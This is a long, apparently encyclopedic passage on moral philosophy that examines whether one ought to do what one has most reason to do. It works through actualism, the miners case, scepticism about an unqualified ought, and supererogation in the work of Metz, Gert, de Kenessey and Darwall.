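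Actualists and possibilists can both accept the ought-most-reason principle, because they can disagree about how much reason the professor has to accept. But actualism is harder to combine with the principle than it looks. Jackson and Pargetter hold that whether someone ought to do a particular act depends on how it compares with what he would do instead. On this test the professor ought to decline. But they hold that what he ought to do over the whole period depends on how the most specific courses of action open to him compare. On that test he ought to accept and write, and he can't both accept and decline. The single-act reading of "most reason" similarly implied that Nora ought to go to the coast and also to her sister's.

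Portmore uses a medical case to turn this into a formal contradiction. Dr Singh's patient, Patrick, has a painful but non-fatal condition. Two drugs, A and B, would cure him if he took both, but either alone would kill him at once, and with neither he would be in pain for life. Dr Singh has a grudge against Patrick and is going to give him only drug A. If she responded properly to her reasons, she would form the intention to give him both drugs and would carry it out. Suppose that only the outcome matters here, and that she has decisive reason to do something if and only if it would have the best outcome.

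- Giving both drugs would have the best outcome, so she has decisive reason to give both.
- Giving both drugs entails giving drug A.
- If someone has decisive reason to do one thing, and doing it entails doing another, she has decisive reason to do the other. So Dr Singh has decisive reason to give drug A.
- But if she gave drug A she would not give drug B, and Patrick would die. Giving drug A would not have the best outcome, so she does not have decisive reason to give it.

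The step most open to doubt is the inference that if you have decisive reason to do one act, you also have decisive reason to do any act it entails. Standard deontic logic includes a similar inference. Portmore defends the step by arguing that if you have decisive reason to drive under 65 miles an hour, you surely have decisive reason to drive under 100.

He solves this by giving up the assumption that we should assess every option by its own outcome. On his view, which he calls maximalism, we should assess only maximal options this way. A maximal option is one that no other option entails, except options that are exactly as good. Suppose you will win a million dollars if you think of any number above 10, and nothing else matters. Thinking of 11 is then a maximal option, because any more specific version of it would be just as good. A less specific option inherits its reasons from the best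 maximal option that includes it. Dr Singh therefore has decisive reason to give drug A, because she has decisive reason to give both.

Portmore's view lets him keep the ought-most-reason principle, but he has to deny that the amount of reason for an act depends on how good that act would be. Suppose it would be best to kiss your partner passionately, but if you kissed her at all you would do it without passion, which would be a disaster. On Portmore's view you have as much reason to kiss her as to kiss her passionately, and the disaster doesn't count against kissing her.

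This is easier to accept given that he limits a person's options to what is now under her rational control, roughly what she could do by responding to her reasons. If the professor's habit is so strong that no intention he could form now would lead to a review, then accepting and writing isn't one of his options, and he ought to decline. If he could overcome the habit, he ought to accept. An earlier version of the view, in *What Are Our Options?*, limits a person's options to actions that she can "scrupulously" secure at the time.

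The obvious objection is that a professor who could overcome his habit but won't may accept because he ought to, and so bring about the worst outcome. Portmore can answer that the professor ought to accept only as part of accepting and writing, and has done only half of that. This seems right, but it doesn't help someone who has to deal with the professor as he is. Perhaps he ought to accept and write, but if he isn't going to write, he ought to decline. A possibilist can agree with this. The principle is true on this account as long as both ought and most reason apply first to complete courses of action.

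### The miners

In another well-known case, ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and the evidence makes the two equally likely. Flood water is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block the right shaft, everyone lives, and if they block the wrong one, everyone dies. If they block neither, the water will spread between the shafts and kill one miner. The case goes back to Donald Regan, and Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane made it a standard test for theories of "ought".

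| Option | Deaths if miners are in A | Deaths if miners are in B | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the miners are in fact in shaft A. Given all the facts, the rescuers have most reason to block A, since that would save everyone. Yet it seems clear that they ought to block neither, because blocking either shaft would be a reckless gamble. This appears to be a case where people ought not to do what they have most reason to do.

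But the two claims are relative to different information. Relative to all the facts, the rescuers have most reason to block A and ought to block A. Relative to their evidence, they have most reason to block neither shaft and ought to block neither, because that saves nine miners for certain, while blocking either shaft saves five on average. As with the message that Nora hasn't seen, the principle seems to fail only if one judges what people have most reason to do by the facts and what they ought to do by their evidence.

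An argument about the case goes wrong in the same way. The argument is that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. Each conditional sounds true, but the "if" leads us to suppose that the rescuers have learned where the miners are. The conclusion doesn't follow for rescuers who don't know where the miners are.

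What one ought to do on one's evidence can differ from one's best guess about what one ought to do given the facts. In the miners case, the rescuers ought, on their evidence, to block neither shaft, although they know that this is not the best option given the facts. Risberg discusses a case of Frank Jackson's with the same structure. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one would cure him and the other would kill him, and she can't tell which is which. Tossing a coin between B and C would give her the best chance of choosing the best drug, but it would be a terrible thing to do. She ought to give him drug A, although she knows that one of the others would be better.

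The miners case also raises a problem for a principle about less specific options. The best option is a way of blocking a shaft, so on Portmore's approach the rescuers ought, in the fact-relative sense, to block a shaft. But someone who learned only this, and not which shaft to block, would do worse by acting on it. *Monotonicity and inadvisable oughts* (2020) quotes a comparison of this case with Professor Procrastinate. In both, choosing the best general option can lead to the worst specific one. However, the professor would go wrong through his own later choices, while the rescuers would go wrong only because they don't know which shaft to block.

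People can be ignorant about values as well as facts. Jackson thought that Jill ought to do whatever has the highest expected value, given her own beliefs about how likely each outcome is. Risberg objects that she may not know how good the outcomes are either. Someone deciding whether to have children may be unsure what she owes to people who don't exist yet, and she has to decide before philosophers settle the question. If we introduce an ought relative to her moral beliefs, we have to relativise her reasons in the same way. We also add another ought that she may be unsure about.

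### Whether there is a single ought

Michael Zimmerman uses a variation on Jill's case to illustrate a problem with having several oughts relative to different information. Drug A is best for her patient, but she believes B is best, and her evidence points to C. A well-informed adviser tells her that she objectively ought to give him A, subjectively ought to give him B, and on her evidence ought to give him C. Jill complains that this is no help and asks, "Which 'ought' ought I to act on?"

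The same question comes up when morality conflicts with self-interest, even if the person knows all the facts. In *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter*, Baker argues that this question has no answer. His main example is Gyges, the shepherd in Plato's *Republic* who could make himself king by murder and get away with it. Gyges prudentially ought to kill the king and morally ought not to. Baker denies that there is anything Gyges ought to do "simpliciter", that is, without qualification. If he is right, the final ought in the ought-most-reason principle doesn't exist.

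David Copp argued earlier that the idea of an unqualified ought is contradictory. Suppose that some standard is the most important of all. It must be the most important according to some standard. If it is the most important only by its own measure, that proves nothing, since morality comes first by moral standards and self-interest comes first by self-interested ones. If it is the most important according to another standard, that other standard must be more important still, which contradicts the supposition. Baker thinks this argument fails because a standard's supremacy could be a basic fact that nothing else explains.

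Baker argues that nobody has managed to say what makes the unqualified ought special. The conflict arose because Gyges was subject to too many oughts, so adding another helps only if it has some authority that the others lack. Philosophers say that it "overrides" the others or determines what people "really" ought to do, but "overrides" is a metaphor and "really" only adds emphasis. If they mean that Gyges ought, in the unqualified sense, to obey the unqualified ought, the explanation is circular and doesn't set that ought apart, since he also prudentially ought to obey the prudential one. If they mean that the unqualified ought moves people to act, they are no longer explaining its authority, since a strong desire would do that too.

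The obvious reply is that the unqualified ought takes account of all the reasons, while the moral and prudential oughts each leave some out. Baker asks whether "all the reasons" include reasons of etiquette and other social conventions. If they don't, we still have to explain why the unqualified ought has authority over etiquette, which isn't based on a subset of those reasons. If they do, they also include the reasons supplied by the Mafia's code of silence. A mafioso would then have a genuine reason to torture an informer, because it would deter others, even if he has come to hate the Mafia. Baker thinks this is coherent but too bizarre to be what anybody means.

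Portmore thinks the ordinary word "ought" expresses the unqualified notion. In 2020 he searched the website of *The New York Times* and got 820,437 results for "ought", two for "legally ought", one for "morally ought" and none for "prudentially ought". He argues that when people say someone ought to do something, they usually mean that she would be making a mistake about her reasons in general if she didn't. Nobody would tell a diabetic with dangerously low blood sugar that she ought to wait until everyone has their food, although etiquette requires it.

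Portmore also points out that anyone can invent a standard, such as a "many-books" standard that an act meets if it involves touching at least three books. Going for a run violates that standard, but nobody thinks this makes it a mistake. This suggests an answer to Baker's question about conventions. The Mafia's code may be like the many-books standard in giving people no reason to follow it. Baker would reply that the code does supply reasons according to its own standard, and that Portmore is appealing to unqualified reasons, which need explaining just as much as the unqualified ought.

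Baker also denies that an unqualified word must express an unqualified notion. One can say, "Nixon ought to have burned the tapes," while believing that he ought to have confessed, because the context makes clear that the remark is only about what would have served Nixon's interests. This explains why the newspaper search is weak evidence, but it doesn't show that "ought" is always restricted in this way.

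Examples in which we seem to settle a conflict are better evidence for the unqualified ought. Suppose that Portmore has promised to help a student with her paper on Friday afternoon but is tired and would like a nap. Morally he ought to meet her and prudentially he ought to sleep, but it seems that, all things considered, he ought to meet her. If he has just cracked a tooth, however, and will suffer agony and pay thousands of dollars extra unless he sees his dentist that afternoon, it seems that he ought to go to the dentist. In a similar example from Judith Jarvis Thomson, Alfred is ill and asks whether he ought to take a medicine that tastes awful but will cure him. If we answered that he ought to as far as his health goes and ought not to as far as enjoyment goes, he would still ask whether he ought to take it.

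Baker thinks that Alfred wants us to come up with an ought that will move him, as one might ask a friend to suggest a restaurant, hoping she will think of an attractive one. People do sometimes ask for advice in that spirit, but Alfred may also want to know whether refusing the medicine would be a mistake, and on Baker's account he can be mistaken only about some particular standard. Most people would find that hard to believe about the medicine, though it is less clear what they should say about Gyges. Baker's best point is that the defenders haven't defined the unqualified ought. But he doesn't demand definitions of everyday words such as "ought" and "reason", so the dispute depends largely on whether Alfred's question uses the everyday word or a philosopher's invention.

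If Baker is right, there would be no unqualified ought, and since his argument applies equally to reasons "simpliciter", there would be no unqualified most reason either. The ought-most-reason principle would then have nothing to be about, rather than being false. Restricted versions could still be true, such as the principle that one morally ought to do what one has most moral reason to do.

In *Subjectivist Theories of Normative Language*, Evers shows how tight the restricted connection can be. On Stephen Finlay's theory, ought-claims are relative to ends. "You ought to run", relative to the end of catching a train, means that if you are to catch it, you are more likely to run than to do anything else. A reason is a fact that explains why an act makes the end more likely, and there is most reason for the act that makes it most likely. Suppose you will either run, with an 80 per cent chance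 of catching the train, or walk, with a 20 per cent chance, and we treat running and walking as equally likely to begin with. Then if you catch the train, the chance that you ran is also 80 per cent. When we treat the acts as equally likely to begin with, the act that makes the end most likely is always the act that is most likely given the end. So on this theory, what you ought to do relative to an end is always what there is most reason to do relative to that end.

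The proof fails when a person has two ends. Suppose walking gives you a 90 per cent chance of seeing a pretty shop window. That is higher than 80 per cent, but it isn't a stronger reason to walk if the train is taking you to hospital. Evers concludes that probabilities alone can't measure how strong a reason is, because they don't reflect how much an end matters. If we instead multiply each probability by the end's importance to the person, "ought" entails "most reason" only when the "ought" is relative to the end of getting the highest expected value. It is least clear that such a common end exists in the conflicts between standards that Baker describes.

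### What one ought to do and what to do

Risberg takes a different view of the questions Jill and Gyges ask. He allows that there may be an all-things-considered ought, and that people may know what it requires, but denies that they are asking about it when they deliberate.

Risberg's argument is a thought experiment. Suppose that you can prevent great suffering by telling a lie, but that, contrary to what almost everyone believes, you ought to tell the truth, both morally and all things considered. You might accept this and tell the truth, decide to lie even though you ought not to, or remain undecided. Risberg thinks that all of these reactions make sense, and that if you are undecided, you are unsure about something even though you know every normative truth. So what you are unsure about can't be a normative truth.

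Risberg proposes that the remaining question is what to do, and that one answers it by forming an intention. Since an intention is neither true nor false, the question has no true answer. Allan Gibbard had already suggested that to judge what one ought to do is, roughly, to make a plan. Risberg applies this account only to the question of what to do, and still treats judgements about what one ought to do as beliefs that can be true or false. On this view, Jill hasn't yet decided which drug to give, but she isn't looking for a further "ought" to choose between the others.

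This doesn't contradict the ought-most-reason principle, but it undermines the argument from deliberation. If deliberation ends in an intention rather than a belief about what one ought to do, its need for a single outcome is no evidence that there is a single ought. Defenders of the principle would have to rely on the claim that reasons determine what one ought to do, and on how odd it sounds to deny the connection.

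Derek Parfit remarked about a related argument that if you should do something, it isn't an open question whether you should do it, and the same point applies here. Risberg agrees, but says that this is trivial and doesn't settle whether to do it. A more serious difficulty is to explain why people who are trying to decide what to do so often ask what they ought to do. Risberg suggests that they may not have noticed that the two questions differ, that they are sometimes just curious, and that they usually want to do the right thing and need to know what it is.

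It is less clear that the thought experiment shows what Risberg needs. If Nora concludes that she ought to go to lunch and then stays at home, most people would say that she answered her question and failed to act on the answer. Risberg would say that she answered two questions, one about what she ought to do and one about what to do. Likewise, the person who learns the outrageous truth about lying may be weak-willed, or may not really believe it, and so may not face a further question. Risberg tries to rule out disbelief by stipulating that the claim is true, but to imagine deliberating about it we have to imagine accepting it, and it is hard to be sure that we have succeeded.

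## Ought, must and may: the problem of optional good acts

Nora ought to keep her lunch date, and most people would add that she has to. In other cases, only one of these verdicts holds. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to derive every verdict from the balance of reasons. Metz gives two examples.

Suppose Anna could give almost all her annual income to charities that feed starving people. The worse the suffering, the stronger her reason to give, so it could be strong enough to outweigh her reasons for keeping the money. Yet hardly anyone thinks she has to give it. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning that they are optional but better than what is required. If "ought" expresses a requirement, the ought-most-reason principle would imply that Anna has a duty to give.

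Now suppose Nora has a free evening and could go to the cinema, go to the theatre or stay at home with a book. She has good reasons for all three, but slightly more reason to go to the theatre, because she hasn't been for months. A friend might well advise her to go. But she wouldn't be at fault for staying at home, whereas she would be for skipping the lunch. The principle implies the same verdict about the theatre and the lunch, so it doesn't capture this difference.

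### "Ought" is weaker than "must"

The simplest reply is that the principle is about what people ought to do, not what they must do. "You ought to see that play, but you don't have to" makes sense. "You have to see a dentist, but it's not true that you ought to" and "You ought to go, but you may not" both sound like contradictions. So "must" seems to imply "ought", and "ought" seems to imply "may", but not the other way round. *Formalizing Reasons, Oughts, and Requirements* (2021) cites Snedegar for the view that the linguistic evidence as a whole supports these implications. Linguists call "ought" a weak necessity modal and "must" a strong one, and Silk's *Weak and strong necessity modals* (2022) takes its title from that distinction.

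This reply works well for the theatre, since Nora ought to go but doesn't have to, and it may work for Anna too. Metz ends up saying that a supererogatory act can be what someone ought to do, in the sense that it is her best option, although she isn't required to do it. People who find this hard to accept may be hearing "ought" as "must", which is often what speakers mean by it.

But the reply only moves the problem. If reasons explain every verdict, they also have to explain what people must do, and having most reason to do something doesn't mean you must do it. One idea is that fewer considerations affect what you must do than what you ought to do. Suppose three roads lead to the airport and you would like a quick journey. You ought to take the fastest, but you don't have to, because the others will get you there too. What you must do depends only on your main aim of reaching the airport,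 while what you ought to do also depends on your lesser preference for speed. Similarly, Nora's wish for a change may be too minor to affect what she must do, though it affects what she ought to do.

This would explain both verdicts with one kind of reason. But it can't easily explain why Anna may keep her money, because the lives of starving people are not a minor consideration. Most philosophers who have tried to solve the problem have therefore distinguished two kinds of reasons, or two ways in which reasons can be strong. Snedegar calls this the "Two Kinds of Reasons" strategy in *Reasons, oughts, and requirements* (2016). One kind of reason explains oughts and the other explains requirements. It is then difficult to explain why the two verdicts are connected. If the two kinds of reasons are independent, it is hard to see what would guarantee that people ought to do whatever they are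 required to do.

### Enticing reasons and criticism

The moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks that some reasons are merely enticing. Fine weather, for example, is a reason to take a walk, but however strong such reasons become, they never make it true that someone ought to do what they favour. This explains why Nora isn't required to go to the theatre, but it also implies that it isn't true that she ought to go, although it seems one should advise her to. Nor does it help with Anna. Her reason to feed people isn't an enticement, since the same need would surely require her to give a little if she could do so without any sacrifice. And if an enticing reason is just one that can't generate an ought, then Dancy has classified reasons by the verdicts they support without explaining those verdicts.

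Greenspan's distinction between reasons that rule an act out and reasons that merely make it eligible works better. In her terms, Nora's enjoyment of the theatre gives nobody grounds to criticise her for choosing the book. The starving people's need may be grounds to criticise Anna for keeping her money, but the enormous sacrifice of giving it up could be an adequate answer.

That gives plausible verdicts in both cases, but Metz's objection that many reasons have nothing to do with criticism still applies. Metz also thinks that explaining reasons in terms of rational criticism goes in the wrong direction, because the notion of a reason is clearer. If Greenspan is right, requirement depends on reasons only because reasons depend on what is open to criticism, and openness to criticism looks like a further basic notion.

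### Requiring and justifying strength

Joshua Gert makes a similar distinction about the strength of reasons. A reason has requiring strength to the extent that it can make an act mandatory, and justifying strength to the extent that it can make an act permissible. A single reason can have a lot of one and little of the other. A review of Gert's book *Brute Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his central claim that however strong the justification for an act, it never follows from this alone that one is required to do it.

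Gert argues in *Requiring and justifying* (2003) that if each reason had only one strength, we would have to accept absurd comparisons. Suppose you can save forty children from severe malnutrition by running a serious risk of death. It would be rational either to do it or to refuse. Now suppose you can save them by paying $200. Gert is concerned here with rationality, not morality, and someone who refuses to pay may be mean without being irrational. If having a rational choice between two options showed that the reasons for them were about equally strong, then the reason to save the children would be about as strong as the reason to avoid a serious risk of death, and also about as strong as the reason to keep $200. But nobody thinks the reason to avoid a serious risk of death is only about as strong as the reason to keep $200. Gert would say that the children's need has great justifying strength,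 enough to make the risk rational, but little requiring strength.

To see how this applies to Anna, we can give each option two invented numbers.

| Option | Requiring strength | Justifying strength |
|---|---|---|
| Donating | 10 | 100 |
| Keeping the money | 5 | 50 |

An act is permissible if the justifying strength of the reasons for it is at least as great as the requiring strength of the reasons for the alternative. So there are two comparisons to make, as if on two pairs of scales:

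- Donating is permissible, because its justifying strength of 100 exceeds the requiring strength of 5 for keeping the money.
- Keeping the money is permissible, because its justifying strength of 50 exceeds the requiring strength of 10 for donating.

Anna may do either. If the requiring strength of her reasons to donate rose to 60, she would have to donate. She would also have to donate if she were so rich that the justifying strength of her reasons to keep the money fell below 10.

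A single pair of scales can't give this result. As Tucker (2021) points out in *Weighing Reasons Against*, whatever pushes one act towards being permissible on such scales must push the alternative towards being impermissible. Anna would have only one permissible option unless the pans balanced exactly. Exact balance isn't a plausible explanation of her freedom either, as a similar case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* shows. Suppose you could save a child from a burning building, but only by suffering severe burns. You may go in, but you don't have to. If the child were also holding a small dog, you would have more reason to go in, but you still wouldn't have to.

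The view that the reasons are on a par, in Chang's sense, can explain why the dog makes no difference. But if the options are on a par, neither is better, and rescuing the child seems clearly better than watching. On Gert's view, the rescue can be better and still optional. In the table, Anna's reasons for donating are stronger in both respects. Gert (2009), in *Fitting the view into the contemporary debate*, accepts that people may rationally act on the weaker of two opposed reasons, whichever kind of strength one uses to compare them.

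This raises a question about the ought-most-reason principle, because each reason now has two strengths instead of one. Anna has most reason to donate on either measure, so she ought to donate, though she doesn't have to. But suppose the requiring strength of keeping the money were 12 instead of 5. She would then have more requiring reason to keep it but more justifying reason to donate it. "Most reason" would be ambiguous, so formal treatments have to specify how it relates to each strength.

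Cases with three options add a further complication. Frances Kamm imagines that you have promised to meet a friend at a café and pass the burning building on the way. You may rescue the child, although this means breaking your promise and being badly burned. You may also go on to the café, but you may not just stand and watch. This is puzzling. If the only alternative is the rescue, you may watch, because avoiding the burns is a good enough reason. It seems, then, that you should easily be allowed to watch instead of keeping the promise, which matters much less than the rescue.

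The encyclopedia's explanation is that the strength of your reason to watch depends on what you would otherwise do. Watching spares you the burns you would get in the rescue, but it spares you nothing compared with going to the café, where you wouldn't be burned either. So the promise is enough to rule out watching, even though it is weaker than the reason to rescue the child. If this is right, we have to compare the options in pairs, and we can't assign a reason one fixed pair of numbers for every comparison.

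Berker, in *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits*, rejects the distinction between requiring and justifying strength. He argues that we can't define a reason's weight by when an act has some overall status, such as being permissible. He also argues that the rules philosophers have proposed for combining the two strengths give wildly implausible verdicts. The rule above could give such a verdict. Suppose that the reason to save a stranger's life always has a requiring strength of 10 and a justifying strength of 100, that these strengths add up, and that you can save either one stranger or ten others without any sacrifice. The reasons to save the ten have a total requiring strength of 100, which equals the justifying strength of your reason to save the one, so it would be permissible to save the one and let the ten die. Gert's defenders could deny that the strengths add up this way,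 or that a stranger's need has so much justifying strength here, but if they choose the numbers to fit the verdicts, the numbers don't explain why the verdicts are correct.

Whether Gert has introduced a second basic notion depends on what justifying and requiring strength are. Both belong to reasons, so requirement is not a separate basic notion. But we understand requiring strength as the power to make acts required. Unless we can explain it some other way, requirement seems to be part of what it is for a reason to be strong.

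### Reasons to require, and reasons against the alternatives

Matt Bedke tries to avoid this by explaining requirement in terms of what people have reason to demand. Requiring something of someone is an act, and there can be reasons for and against it. In one of his examples, Alf ought to go to a noon meeting at his office, but he may skip it. On Bedke's account, Alf ought to go because he has most reason to, and he may skip it because there isn't most reason to require him to go. If we explain the lunch and the theatre in the same way, there is most reason for people to insist that Nora keep her promise, but not for them to insist that she see a play.

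However, reasons to demand an act can differ from reasons to do it. In a variation on Sartre's case, the student's mother sees that indecision is destroying him, and has most reason to order him to go and fight, because he could then live with his choice. Her reason for giving the order doesn't seem to make it wrong for him to stay, and it may not even be true that he ought to go. On a version of Bedke's view that Snedegar considers, someone is therefore required to do an act if and only if she has most reason to do it and there is most reason to require it of her.

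This guarantees that people ought to do what they must, but Metz complains that the first condition is there only to get the right result. Stephen Darwall's work suggests justifying it on the grounds that it makes no sense to demand an act of someone and blame her for omitting it if her reasons didn't support it. Snedegar replies that this justification conflicts with a combination of views that seems possible. Some philosophers think people's reasons depend on their desires, and they may also think we can require people to do things that don't serve their desires.

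Metz's own account uses only the distinction between reasons for an act and reasons against it. A person, A, ought to do an act exactly when "there is a set of considerations that gives A greater reason" to do it. Greater reason means, as before, more net reason than there is for the alternatives. A is required to do an act if and only if "some consideration(s), F, give(s) A reason for" doing it and "F also gives A sufficient reason against" doing anything else. Reasons against an alternative are sufficient when they outweigh the reasons for it.

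Metz thinks this explains the difference between the lunch and the theatre. The promise is a reason for going to lunch and also a reason against anything that would stop Nora from going. The pleasure of the theatre is a reason to go there, but not a reason against going to the cinema. We can recognise the difference by which reactions are appropriate. If someone does what she has undefeated reason against doing, other people may appropriately resent or disapprove of it. If she merely fails to do something she had undefeated reason to do, generally the most that is appropriate is her own regret.

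Someone who can only choose how badly to harm another person must choose the least harm, although nothing counts in favour of any option. Metz therefore drops the condition that there must be a reason for the required act and keeps only the condition about the alternatives. Another difficult case is a sunny day on which Nora can only go to the plaza, go to the cinema or stay at home. If the sunshine counts against the last two, she is required to go to the plaza, which is absurd. Metz replies that missing a pleasure isn't a reason against anything, so the sunshine counts only in favour of going to the plaza.

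Metz's account still seems to give the wrong result when there are strong reasons against the required act itself. Suppose Nora has a dangerous infection and would pass it on to everyone in the restaurant. Her promise is a reason to go, and it outweighs her wish to watch television, so she has sufficient reason against staying at home. By Metz's definition, she is therefore required to go to lunch. The infection is a reason against going, but Metz denies that a reason against one act is in general a reason for another, so the infection doesn't support staying at home. Metz could add that nobody is required to do an act unless she has greater reason to do it. But Metz criticises that kind of condition in the revised version of Bedke's view.

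Supererogation is also harder for Metz than it first seems. Suppose that someone could save five people by risking his life in a burning building. The fact that they would otherwise die surely counts against staying outside. Metz replies that it doesn't count decisively against this, although there is most reason to go in, and appeals to the same intuition that makes the rescue seem optional. This may be the right verdict, but if we have to know that the rescue is optional before we can tell whether the reason against staying outside is decisive, then the reason doesn't explain why the rescue is optional. Metz's account avoids a basic notion of requirement, but only by treating "counting against" as a separate relation that we identify partly by when resentment is appropriate.

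### When moral reasons are decisive

The problem is sharper for moral requirements. In *The Relation between Moral Reasons and Moral Requirement*, De Kenessey rejects the obvious view that people are morally required to do whatever they have most moral reason to do, because it leaves no room for moral options. If he could spend Saturday volunteering for Oxfam or playing video games, volunteering would be morally better, but playing seems permissible.

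What we are morally required to do depends partly on our nonmoral reasons, so we can't explain optional good acts just by saying that moral reasons require an act only when they are strong enough. In an example of Snedegar's, one button sends $1,000 to Oxfam, and another sends $999 and burns the remaining dollar. You are surely required to press the first, although only a dollar is at stake. Yet de Kenessey isn't required to volunteer on Saturday instead of playing video games, even if he would raise $100. The difference is that he has some reason to play video games, while you have no reason to burn a dollar.

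De Kenessey proposes that an act is morally required if and only if the moral reasons for it are decisive, meaning that they alone outweigh all the reasons for any alternative. He compares this with a simplified version of a view of Portmore's, on which an act is morally required if someone has both most moral reason and most reason overall to do it. The two views differ about Joan, who is choosing between a consulting job in Dallas and a publishing job in New York. Dallas is warm and near her parents, but she has always wanted to work in publishing. If she accepts the publishing job, her employer will also pay for its thirty employees to spend a day clearing rubbish from a beach.

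Suppose that Joan's nonmoral reasons have a strength of 7 for publishing and 6 for consulting, and that the clean beach gives her a moral reason of strength 1 for publishing. She then has most moral reason to choose publishing, and most reason overall, by 8 to 6. Portmore's view therefore implies that it would be morally wrong to take the consulting job in Dallas. De Kenessey finds that absurd and holds that she isn't morally required to go into publishing, because the clean beach has a strength of only 1, much less than the 6 for consulting.

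Thomas Schmidt defends the verdict that Joan is required to choose publishing. Publishing is better for her anyway, so she can provide a moral benefit without being worse off overall, and it may seem that she has no excuse not to. De Kenessey accepts this reasoning if the benefits are interchangeable. If two buttons would each give you a million dollars, and one would also give $100 to Oxfam, you must press that one, because the million is no reason to press one button rather than the other. But a career in publishing doesn't give Joan the warm weather or the home near her parents that she would have in Dallas, so her reasons to prefer Dallas are outweighed rather than cancelled. It isn't clear how similar two benefits have to be before one cancels the other, and some verdicts will depend on this.

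De Kenessey's best argument relies less on intuitions about Joan. Suppose she takes the job in Dallas because she overestimates how much the weather will matter to her. She gives the clean beach the weight it deserves. Her mistake is about her own good, and it would be odd to blame her morally for it. De Kenessey thinks that anyone who does wrong without an excuse must have given too little weight to moral reasons, either in deciding what to do or in acting on her decision. Unlike Portmore's view, his guarantees this, because if the moral reasons alone are decisive, anyone who gave them their full weight would do the required act.

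This account explains both requirement and the two strengths in terms of reasons. Nonmoral reasons can make an act morally permissible but never morally required, while moral reasons can do both. De Kenessey therefore doesn't need to treat the difference in strength as basic, but he does need a distinction between moral and nonmoral reasons. His account also leaves less room for supererogation than it seems to. If Anna's moral reasons to give away her income outweigh all her reasons to keep it, as Metz supposes, then the account implies that she is morally required to give it away. De Kenessey can avoid this only by denying that her moral reasons alone outweigh her reasons to keep it. Then either she doesn't have most reason to give it away, or she has most reason to do so only with the help of nonmoral reasons, such as the satisfaction she would get from giving.

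Some cases do have that form. De Kenessey borrows from Alfred Archer the example of "Free Help Guy", a man who offered free help to anyone who got in touch, and said he had gained more than anyone else. His help seems supererogatory even if he had most reason to give it. But someone who gives up her life for strangers doesn't usually gain by it. If she had most reason to make that sacrifice, and her reasons were all moral, de Kenessey would have to say that she was morally required to make it.

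### Obligation and blame

Darwall (2017), in *What Are Moral Reasons?*, argues that no amount of moral reason could add up to an obligation, because people can agree about the reasons and coherently disagree about the obligation. Imagine two philosophers who agree that morality always most recommends the act with the best consequences. One thinks that anything less is wrong, while the other, following Samuel Scheffler, thinks that people may do less when the best act would require too great a sacrifice. Since they agree about which act has most moral reason behind it, calling an act obligatory must mean something more. Darwall traces the point to Francisco Suárez, who in the early seventeenth century distinguished law from counsel, or advice, which people can ignore without breaking a law, however good it is.

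Darwall holds that the missing element is accountability. On his view, an act is wrong if and only if it would be blameworthy to do it without an adequate excuse. Blaming someone, as he understands it, means holding her responsible, not just finding fault with her, and implicitly demanding that she hold herself responsible too, for example by feeling guilty. When Nora breaks her promise for the sake of a television programme, her friend can reasonably demand an explanation, which he couldn't do if she had merely chosen a book over a play.

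Blame also explains why people always have most reason to do what they are morally obliged to do. Darwall argues that it is incoherent to blame someone while accepting that she had sufficient reason to act as she did, because if she can show that she had, she has justified herself. Other kinds of disapproval are compatible with accepting that she had sufficient reason. Someone might think less of the painter Gauguin for leaving his family to work in Tahiti and still think that his art gave him sufficient reason to go, but anyone who blames him must deny that it did.

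The disagreement between the two philosophers shows that "obligatory" doesn't mean "supported by most moral reason", but it leaves open whether reasons can explain obligation. Darwall himself treats blameworthiness as a matter of normative reasons to blame. So a philosopher who takes reasons to be basic can say that an act is obligatory if there would be sufficient reason to blame someone for omitting it without an excuse. This explains obligation by reasons for blame as well as reasons for the act. The account would have to exclude reasons that make blame useful when nobody deserves it, and explain what gives people the standing to make demands on one another. If that standing doesn't come from reasons, the account needs a second basic notion.

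Darwall also proposes that a moral reason is a fact that tends to make an act obligatory. Many philosophers start with moral reasons and try to derive obligations from them, but he thinks we can't say what makes a reason moral without mentioning obligation. A reason isn't moral just because it applies whatever the person wants, since reasons of self-interest can also apply that way. And if we define moral reasons as those that concern everyone's good, we label a group of reasons without showing that it matters whether a reason belongs to it.

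This fits supererogation well. The starving people's need tends to make it obligatory for Anna to give, and would do so if giving required less sacrifice from her. The sacrifice prevents the obligation but doesn't remove the tendency, which is why giving is still morally better. By contrast, if Nora's friend releases her from her promise, the promise no longer tends to make it wrong to stay at home, so going to lunch isn't supererogatory. But if Darwall is right, de Kenessey can't take the notion of a moral reason for granted in explaining moral requirement, since that notion already involves obligation.

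Darwall also holds that an act's wrongness is a further reason not to do it, besides the facts that make it wrong. But he thinks that only those facts are reasons to blame people for doing it. *Compunction, Buck-Passing, and Moral Reasons*, a reply to Darwall, argues that he has insufficient grounds for treating the two sorts of reasons differently. Compunction, the unease people feel about their own wrongdoing, is a moral reaction just as blame is. Metz also denies that wrongness is a reason in its own right. If it were, as Darwall holds, some reasons would depend on requirements, and anyone who explained requirements by reasons would have to leave those reasons out of the explanation to avoid circularity.

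## The view that reasons are the basic normative notion

On the reasons-first view, reasons explain obligation, ought, value, rationality and every other normative notion, so a single normative notion that reasons couldn't explain would refute it. Obligation may be such a notion if Darwall is right that no amount of moral reason adds up to an obligation. Critics sometimes call the view orthodox, but Mark Schroeder (2020), who defends it, says in *The fundamental reason for reasons fundamentalism* that only a few philosophers have wholeheartedly endorsed it.

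### What the view claims

The view consists of two claims:

- There is no correct analysis of the reason relation in other normative terms.
- There is a correct analysis of every other normative notion in terms of the reason relation.

Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, for example by holding that reasons and oughts are both basic. The reverse is harder, because if every other normative notion depends on reasons, analyzing reasons in terms of any of them would be circular.

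On this view, the basic notion is the relation of being a reason, since most facts that are reasons aren't themselves normative. According to Price (2016), in *Review of T.M. Scanlon, 'Being Realistic about Reasons'*, Scanlon takes this relation to have four places: a fact is a reason for a person, in certain conditions, to do or feel something. Joseph Raz held that "the normativity of all that is normative" consists in being a reason, providing one or being otherwise related to reasons. John Skorupski calls normativity "the domain of reasons".

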